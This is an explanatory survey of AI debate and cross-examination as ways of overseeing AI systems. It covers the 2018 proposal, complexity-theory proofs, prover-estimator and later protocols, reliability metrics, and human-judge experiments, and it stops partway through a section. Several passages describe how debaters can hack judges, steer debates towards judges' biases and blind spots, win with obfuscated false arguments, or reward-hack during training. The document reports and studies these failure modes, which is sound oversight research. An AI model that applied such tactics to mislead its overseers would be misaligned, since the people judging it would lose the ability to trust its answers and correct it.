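# How reliable are AI debate and cross-examination as ways to oversee AI systems?

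## How AI debate and cross-examination work and how reliability is measured

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side is right. In cross-examination, someone questions a system about its statements to expose contradictions or gaps. Researchers study both as forms of *scalable oversight*, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks where the supervisor could not tell a good answer from a bad one without help.

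In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a language model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as people can judge the answers. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments for a rater who does not understand the science. The rater then gives the high score to the report that looks right. Debate is meant to get around this problem by having a second AI system look for faults and rewarding it for finding them, so that the judge only has to settle the points on which the two systems disagree.

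### One debate, step by step

In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a tenant may leave a warehouse before the lease ends. The lease is 200 pages long, and only the two debaters have read it. Researchers often run experiments in this kind of hidden-text setting, in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. To start, debater A answers no and debater B answers yes. A then cites clause 14, which fixes the term until 2031. B replies that clause 14 begins "subject to clause 22", and that clause 22 lets a tenant leave after three years on six months' notice. A answers that clause 22 covers only offices. B quotes the definitions on page 3, where "office" means any building on the estate. A has no reply, and the judge, who has now seen two clauses and one definition, rules for B.

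The judge would have ruled for A after the first turn and again after the third. For this reason, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, says a debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure.

The judge also learns something from what A leaves out. If a later amendment had deleted clause 22, A would have had a strong reason to mention it, so A's silence suggests that no such amendment exists. But A may have missed the amendment. Much of the dispute about debate is about how often debaters miss such things, and how often the judge fails to understand the point when a debater does raise it.

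### The 2018 proposal and its image experiment

Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote the proposal while at OpenAI. In their zero-sum game, one side's win is the other's loss, and each side tries only to win. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

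Some of the debate rules would be unusual in a courtroom. Debaters don't have to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. A debater loses if even one of their arguments is refuted, no matter how good the others are. Debaters also can't change position. In the paper's example about where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. If the first then switches to Hawaii, the second should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. These rules keep a debate short because the two sides follow a single line of argument to its end and leave the others unexplored. A judge can still learn from that one line, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two strong Go players is better from a single game.

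Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an argument from complexity theory and one small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, the judge, to name a digit from just six or four of its nonzero pixels, picked at random. Without debate, the judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had six or four. The judge then picked the claimed digit that fitted those pixels better. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

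The test was fairly strict on the honest player, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for every image and counted a loss if any of them won. But the liar had to name a digit in advance, which helped the honest player considerably. When the liar could adapt the lie during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

It is unclear how far this carries over to arguments in words. A player could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them, and the researchers decided beforehand which player would be honest. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximates perfect play, which trained debaters may not reach.

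### Variants and comparison conditions

In many later experiments, the researcher knows the right answer and assigns one debater to argue for it and the other to argue for a wrong one. This makes scoring easy, but it forces one model to argue for something it might never have said, which the 2018 design avoided. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also let the judge question the debaters between turns and dropped the rule that a debater caught lying by its opponent automatically loses. Dropping that rule removes a strong incentive for honesty, because under it a perfect debater would never lie if lies really are easier to refute.

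*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added *open debate*, where one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. In proposer-critic debate, one system gives an answer and the other assesses or attacks it. In the version used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree, and the judge rules only on whether the proposer's answer is correct. This format comes closest to how a developer would use debate, since outside an experiment nobody has a known right answer to assign to a debater.

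Researchers test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. The judge can often ask the consultant questions. The consultant is usually assigned the wrong answer half the time, to represent the worst case of RLHF, where the rater cannot tell right from wrong. This makes consultancy a weak baseline because, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede, a judge who hears only the wrong side in half the cases is bound to struggle. *Open consultancy*, where the consultant picks its own answer, is a fairer comparison.

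The simplest baseline for debate is the judge's accuracy when answering alone. If debate does not improve on that, it has not helped the judge. When the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, this baseline is too easy to beat, because any honest quotation from the text would help. In that setting, it is also useful to compare debate with the judge's accuracy after reading the whole text.

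### What debate is for

One use of debate is to help a judge at the moment of answering. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people picked one of two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate on it and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a statistically significant change. The baseline is the judge's own earlier belief, so the gain depends on where the judges started, and the study was set up so that about half of them began with a false general belief about the topic. The final 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

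The 2018 proposal was to use debate differently, as a source of reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems this way. One side, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, criticises it within a word limit. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The same model plays both sides and learns from the result, a method called self-play.

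After training through debate, a system can answer questions without holding one. During training, an occasional wrong verdict among thousands does little harm, but a mistake the judge makes regularly is worse because the model can learn to win by exploiting it instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

A practice called *multi-agent debate* has little to do with either use. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a version of it as a way to get better answers in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that most of the improvement comes from the vote. In a test with five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for a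 majority vote on the first answers and 73.8% for the best discussion format. In multi-agent debate, no judge weighs the arguments and no model is rewarded for finding a fault, so the results are weak evidence about debate before a judge.

### Cross-examination and copies

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed cross-examination from the law. An examiner model questions another model about a claim it has made, with follow-up questions for at most five turns, and then rules on the claim. In their example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera but names Hymenaeus when the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, and the examiner rejects the claim. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a tighter procedure. A program reads a model's explanation of its answer and writes yes-or-no questions, each with the reply the model would have to give to stay consistent. Any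 other reply counts as an inconsistency. Both methods test whether a model gives consistent answers, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

Questioning can also take place inside a debate. Suppose debater A in the lease case uses "office" in one sense early on but later relies on a different sense. B can ask "what counts as an office?" of a second copy of A that has been shown the transcript only up to that first use. The copy has to answer without seeing which meaning A's later argument depends on.

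Copies are running instances of the same model. They have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and differ only in prompt, role, context and random sampling. Debaters are often copies. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides, and Alice and Bob in the DeepMind experiment are one model under two prompts, each with private reasoning that the other cannot read. Using copies prevents either side from winning merely by being the stronger model, but copies tend to have the same blind spots.

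### Measuring reliability

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (*false acceptance*) or rejecting a right one (*false rejection*). In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers (665) and 30% of the wrong ones (90), so 90 of the 755 accepted answers, or 12%, are wrong. If a debate lowers the false acceptance rate to 20% and the judge still accepts 665 right answers, 60 of the 725 accepted answers, or 8%, are wrong.

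On current evidence, a ten-point drop is about the best one can expect. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in only three of their five model pairings, with drops of 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy. They consider false acceptance the worse error in training because it reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas false rejection only withholds a deserved reward.

The 12% depends on the share of answers that are right as well as on the judge. If only 300 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same judge accepts 285 right answers and 210 wrong ones, so 42% of the accepted answers are wrong.

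*Accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are correct, doesn't show most of this. In the first batch, a judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate, so 70% is the baseline to beat. Two other measures handle such a judge better. One is *macro-F1*, which is based on precision and recall. For wrong answers, precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong (210 of 245 in the first case), and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (210 of 300). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for right ones, giving both the same weight however many there are of each.

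The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four possible outcomes at once:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, around 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. If the judge never rejects anything, the formula divides by zero, and the result is usually taken to be 0. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues track the MCC during training and treat a falling value as the sign that the model is hacking the judge.

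| Judge, with 700 of 1,000 answers right | Accuracy | Wrong among accepted | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70.0% | 30% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Accepts 95% of right, 30% of wrong | 87.5% | 12% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Accepts 95% of right, 20% of wrong | 90.5% | 8% | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Judges can also report how sure they are. A judge is *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated judge who is often unsure can still be useful, because we know which verdicts to set aside. Carro and colleagues found that the verdicts people gave with high confidence after a debate were more reliable than their less confident ones.

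All these measures describe the judge, but for training, the debater's incentive to be honest matters more. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show that a judge can be accurate without giving the debater any such incentive. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who believed whatever it said would therefore be over 90% accurate without providing any oversight. They propose instead the *agent score difference*, which is the log of the probability the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, minus the log of the probability the judge gives a false answer when the system argues for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. For the judge who believes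 everything, it is zero, because that judge believes the system equally in both cases.

When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the measure amounts to the judge's own score, because the transcript is the same whichever debater is called honest. In consultancy, the measure and the judge's score differ. To compute the measure, researchers have to tell a model to argue for a falsehood, so a model that lies badly on request will make honesty look more advantageous than it is.

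## What mathematical proofs show about honest debaters

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised debate, a judge with little computing power can get the right answers to questions far beyond what it could work out alone. This result is narrower than the claim that, in ordinary language, lies are harder to tell than to refute, which no theorem can settle. Theorists have since tried to prove similar results under more realistic conditions.

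### Why an opponent extends what a judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Multiplying two long numbers is in P.

Suppose an AI system wants to convince the judge that 8,051 is not a prime number. The system answers "83 times 97", and the judge checks this by multiplying. The judge doesn't have to trust the system, because no such pair of numbers would exist if the claim were false. Checking the factors of a 600-digit number also takes an instant, even though finding them may be practically impossible. Problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate like this form the class NP.

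Other questions seem to have no short certificate. One example is whether White has a chess move after which every reply by Black loses the queen. One system can name the move but can't show briefly that no reply helps. A second system can name a reply that saves the queen, if there is one, and the judge has to check only the resulting position. A single rebuttal therefore lets the judge decide questions of the form "is there an *x* that works against every *y*?" Complexity theorists believe that many of these lie outside NP.

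If the two sides can keep answering each other, with more turns for longer questions, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This is the 2018 theorem, and its underlying mathematics comes from 1981 work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though almost every specialist expects it to be much larger.

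The jump to PSPACE comes from repeated halving. A computer with limited memory can still run for an enormous number of steps, say 2^100. Nobody could write out every step, but the contents of the memory at any one moment fit in a message. Alice, the debater who claims that the computation ends in "yes", states what the memory holds at the halfway point. Bob, her opponent, says which half contains an error. Alice then states what the memory holds at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 halvings, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

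The same method works on a small scale. Eight payments of 17, 42, 8, 25, 31, 16, 9 and 54 add up to 202, but Alice claims 212. She must give a total for each half, and the two must add up to 212, so she gives 92 for the first four payments and 120 for the last four. The first figure is right, so Bob picks the second. Alice splits it into 47 for the first pair and 73 for the second. Bob picks the second pair, and the judge adds 9 and 54, gets 63 and rules against Alice. She could have hidden the extra 10 elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. With a million payments, the debate would take about 20 turns.

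Irving and colleagues noted that this procedure works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but were unsure whether it gives the right result in general. They also worried about arguments that rest on concepts the judge doesn't understand and nobody can formalise.

### How little the judge has to read

If Alice wrote out every step in advance, Bob could skip the halving and point straight at the wrong one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this move to work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines *debate query complexity* (DQC) as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

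Their simplest result is about a computation made of *s* logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the gate's two inputs and its claimed output:

$$\text{DQC} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

For a computation with 1,048,576 gates, that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more. The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. For a question *n* bits long, the judge never needs more than a fixed multiple of log *n* bits. This limit can't be lowered much, because the judge needs at least about log₂ *n* bits when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question. Letting the judge pick bits at random doesn't help in the cases that matter most.

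The result is less useful for a human judge than it sounds. Reading 23 bits of a circuit is trivial, but a step in a legal or scientific argument can take an hour to understand. The measure also doesn't count the length of the transcript, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper calls Bob's move cross-examination, although Bob only points and never questions Alice. Real questioning could make debate more powerful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that debate with cross-examination corresponds to the larger class NEXP.

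### Three assumptions

The PSPACE theorem assumes best play, meaning that each side always makes its best move. If Bob had picked the first four payments by mistake, he would not have exposed Alice's false total.

The proofs also assume that the judge is right about the final step. They treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a box that takes a question and returns an answer, and they count every answer as true.

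Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument. In the payments example, Bob could do this by adding up the numbers. For harder problems, the 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, which no real AI system can do.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how debate can fail when the honest side can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem had come up on its own in experiments, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters may often drift towards such arguments (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025).

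In the standard example, two debaters argue over whether a number is prime, and the number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. To support this, she divides the whole numbers from 2 up to 10^300 into ten ranges and says that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten statements is false, but not which. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten again. After about 300 turns, one candidate is left, and the judge divides the number by it. Bob wins only if the candidate is one of the two primes, which has a chance of about 2 in 10^300.

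In this case, Bob could explain the Miller-Rabin test if the rules allowed a separate argument. Often there is no such shortcut, and Bob can only say that there must be an error somewhere. The judge can't always accept that claim, because a dishonest Bob could use it to defeat any long, correct argument. But if the judge always rejects it, Alice can win with false arguments.

The 2018 theorem is still correct, since a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor the number. But we can learn little from it about debaters who can build an argument more easily than they can find its flaws.

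### Writing the whole argument out

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which avoids the problem by dropping the repeated splitting. Alice must write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob can then check it from the beginning and stop at the first bad step, which takes about as much work as writing the argument. Alice can no longer claim that a range with 10^299 numbers contains no factor, because she would have to write out all the divisions.

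The judge may have to settle only one step, but even honest debaters can't defend true claims that need very long arguments. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is ten levels deep, it has ten billion final steps. In the later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer having to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

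### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate brings the splitting back but gives Bob an easier job. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false subclaim and only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice, the prover, decides where to look further. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for "yes". Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
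2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules compare what these new probabilities imply for the claim with Bob's earlier figure. If the two differ, Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
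5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it with more reward at stake.
6. At the last level, the judge decides the remaining claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with the verdict.

Alice gains whatever Bob loses. Suppose Alice makes a false claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true, and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every subclaim a probability of 90% and the whole claim a probability of zero, so Bob's figures are consistent. Alice must pick a subclaim where Bob's figure is badly wrong. She will most likely pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that one in the same way, Bob's 10% of doubt spreads over ten new subclaims and he is off by only 1 percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing from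 the false argument.

But an honest Alice has a problem if all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can give exactly the same probabilities, and each one is again only slightly wrong. The protocol can't tell the two situations apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*. Let ε be the largest probability that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. An argument is ρ-stable if

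$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for every ε and every way in which the errors might depend on each other. The smaller ρ is, the less a few errors matter. In the argument with ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 60 studies support it, and 40 of them do. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If errors are spread evenly, each supporting study must have at least a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong for the conclusion to be certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

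If Alice can answer every subclaim and can split the problem in a stable way, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels. If she is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average payoff below that, even when her arguments are unstable and obfuscated. The protocol therefore errs by rejecting some true arguments, which is the safer kind of error. Training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium would produce an Alice who answers almost all questions correctly. The July 2026 revision of the paper fixes an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

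The guarantee that Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's is a weak one in practice. The proof allows Bob a number of calls to Alice that grows as

$$q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$$

where *q* is the number of subclaims per turn, *n* the length of the question and η the margin of error in the payoff. With ten subclaims, five levels and ρ = 4, the margin has to be smaller than about 1/4,096. The formula then gives more than 10^18 calls for each bit of the question, before any constant factor. This is only an upper limit, and a real Bob might need far fewer, but it does mean that the theorem is no help with 60 studies in a single split.

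The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give us a way to find one, because its procedure for constructing Bob needs the true answers at every step. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training would find one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions rather than for each question. It also requires a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it.

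Many mathematical proofs fail the stability condition badly, because one wrong line invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate the less exact ones. That seems sensible, but many real arguments mix the two kinds of subclaim, and it is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

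### The October 2026 protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes two of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if it is, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, by a fixed rule, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, the judge checks one claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

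In the drug example, Alice says that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug. If a majority of the studies don't support it, at least 10 of those 40 statements are false. Bob picks one of the 40 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false one, even if he knows nothing about the studies. If Alice had claimed 50 supporting studies out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol rejects that argument even if it is true.

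For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest total, which is called the *fractional block sensitivity* and is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. For the 40 studies, a weight of 0.1 each is enough, because any 10 of them add up to 1. The total is then 4. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total, so the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

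If Alice's original answer is wrong, this happens at every level with at least that chance, and so

$$P(\text{Alice loses}) \ge \rho^{-d}$$

whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate catches her with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. To be 95% sure of catching her, the judge would need about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human judgment. That is a lot for one question, but with 60 subclaims at each split, checking everything would mean about 778 million judgments.

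An honest Alice always wins if she can find the splits, she can answer every subclaim that comes up, and no split has a sensitivity above the limit. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee applies to every question, and following the protocol is an honest debater's best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable but don't test it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same arguments. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − *e*, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2*e*)ρ^*d* human judgments, even if they can see the whole argument. In the example, 95% reliability takes at least 922 judgments. They call their protocol *instance-optimal* because this limit applies to each argument,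 not only to the worst ones.

This does not contradict the 23 bits in *Debate is efficient with your time*, because Bob there is all-powerful and goes straight to the flaw, while here he has to search for it by sampling. The lower limit also depends on treating human judgment as a black box that one can only question. Classical complexity theory has stronger methods that look inside the box, but they would require someone to read the "code" of human judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a protocol could do better by using the fact that Bob may be able to solve the same problems as Alice.

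Some truths may not fit this kind of protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, cites truths that one can know only by instinct after seeing many examples. For example, an expert may recognise a forged painting without being able to break that judgment down into subclaims. There can also be a convincing step-by-step argument for a false claim.

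### When the judge is wrong about the last step

All these theorems treat the judge's final answer as true. To see how much depends on this, suppose that Alice gives a true argument with 20 steps, and the judge would wrongly reject any given step with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. A dishonest Bob gets to choose which step the judge looks at. The chance that Bob has at least one step to exploit is

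$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So a judge who is right 95% of the time may be open to attack in 64% of debates. With 100 steps, the figure is over 99%. Being able to point at any step saves the judge a lot of reading, but it also gives a dishonest Bob more places to look for a mistake.

The calculation assumes that Bob knows where the judge will go wrong. If the judge's errors are random slips, Bob can't predict them, so he has at most a 5% chance of picking a step that the judge gets wrong. If the errors come in clusters, for example because all 20 steps use statistics that the judge misunderstands, the overall chance also falls towards 5%, although when the judge does err, Bob can exploit every step. Since random slips also do little harm in training, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* deals only with systematic errors, such as those caused by human biases, and leaves open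 how low their rate would have to be.

Stability gives some protection, but not much. By definition, it guarantees that if each final judgment is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer at the top of a debate with *d* levels is wrong with probability at most ρ^*d* ε. With ρ = 4 and a 5% error rate, this bound is 20% after one level and 80% after two. After three it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the error. Keeping the bound below 10% over five levels would require a judge who is wrong no more than about once in 10,000 judgments. These are worst cases, but no theorem described here rules them out.

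People seem to make errors that debaters could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges' verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used a tactic aimed at a known bias, whether or not that side was right. Debate may also help only judges above a minimum level of ability, as Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 (cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*).

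Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has worked on systematic errors. In June 2026 he published a paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata on judge hacking in recursive debate, subtitled "A Call for Solutions". In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris sets out the paper's argument that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes *debate-by-jury*, in which several people judge the debate. This helps when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but if the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make things worse.

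If five jurors are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 steps is exploitable then drops from 64% with a single juror per step to about 2.3%. If the five always make the same mistakes, it stays at 64%. If a common misconception leads 60% of people to get a step wrong, a randomly drawn juror has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of five has a 68% chance, and a majority of 101 has about a 98% chance. A larger jury is more likely to reproduce the majority view, whether or not that view is correct. The same concern applies to AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the size of an AI jury matters less than how far its members' errors depend on each other.

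The other option is to change the debate itself. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers how a protocol might partly compensate for such errors. The design choices include when to consult people, whether to allow counterarguments and how to train the judges. Designers might, for instance, avoid asking people the kinds of question they tend to get wrong, but they would first have to know which questions those are.

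## Experiments with human judges

Researchers can't prove mathematically how well people judge arguments in ordinary language, so they have tested it. The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who read the whole story usually answer correctly, while people who skim it for less than a minute often don't. In one story, an alien ship is carrying off a group of humans, and the question is what the ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the answer sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't know that.

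### Two early experiments with no gain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story. Each argument could have at most 500 characters and up to three short supporting excerpts. Writers earned a bonus five times larger for persuading a judge of a wrong answer than of a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with the excerpts added, and some with both the excerpts and the arguments.

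About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best of the wrong options. Accuracy on these questions rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% with the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not improve it further (71.7%). In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some because they had found them too misleading. Ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick the answer it supported, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than the others.

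The two sides never replied to each other, which might have explained why their arguments didn't help judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had writers rebut the existing arguments. They kept the better half of a pilot group as judges, 16 people, who had up to five minutes for each question and could abstain. With excerpts alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, not a significant difference. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, errors fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

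We can't conclude much from this about questions the judge can't investigate. These judges could search the story themselves, and reading the arguments left them less time to do so. With only two written turns, a debater couldn't press an opponent who dodged the point.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge never saw the story. The 19 participants, who included 12 students from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

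The researchers scored judges by

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who says "50%" at the start and stops there scores −1. Someone who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, before any penalty for length. The average was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 when a single person acted as consultant. By this measure, judges would have done better to flip a coin than to talk to the consultant.

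Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were wrong in 13% of cases when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and in 40% when a human consultant did. When a GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer, judges were wrong in 26% of cases.

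The researchers also examined the wrong verdicts. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a third, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Better debaters and a rule against stopping early should reduce these errors. In consultancy, the most common problem, found in 52% of errors, was that the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage. A more skilful consultant would make this problem worse.

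The ten-point advantage is less certain than the p-value suggests. The test treats the sessions as independent, although the same 19 people took part repeatedly. The researchers also did not introduce consultancy until June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the group of debaters changed over that time. They ran partial checks for these problems, but a properly randomised comparison would have been better.

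### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the hidden-text experiment with AI models on both sides and made the models argue better. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 arguments, and a second model without access to the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The debate had three rounds, and the transcript was limited to 900 words, as in consultancy. Software checked every quotation against the story.

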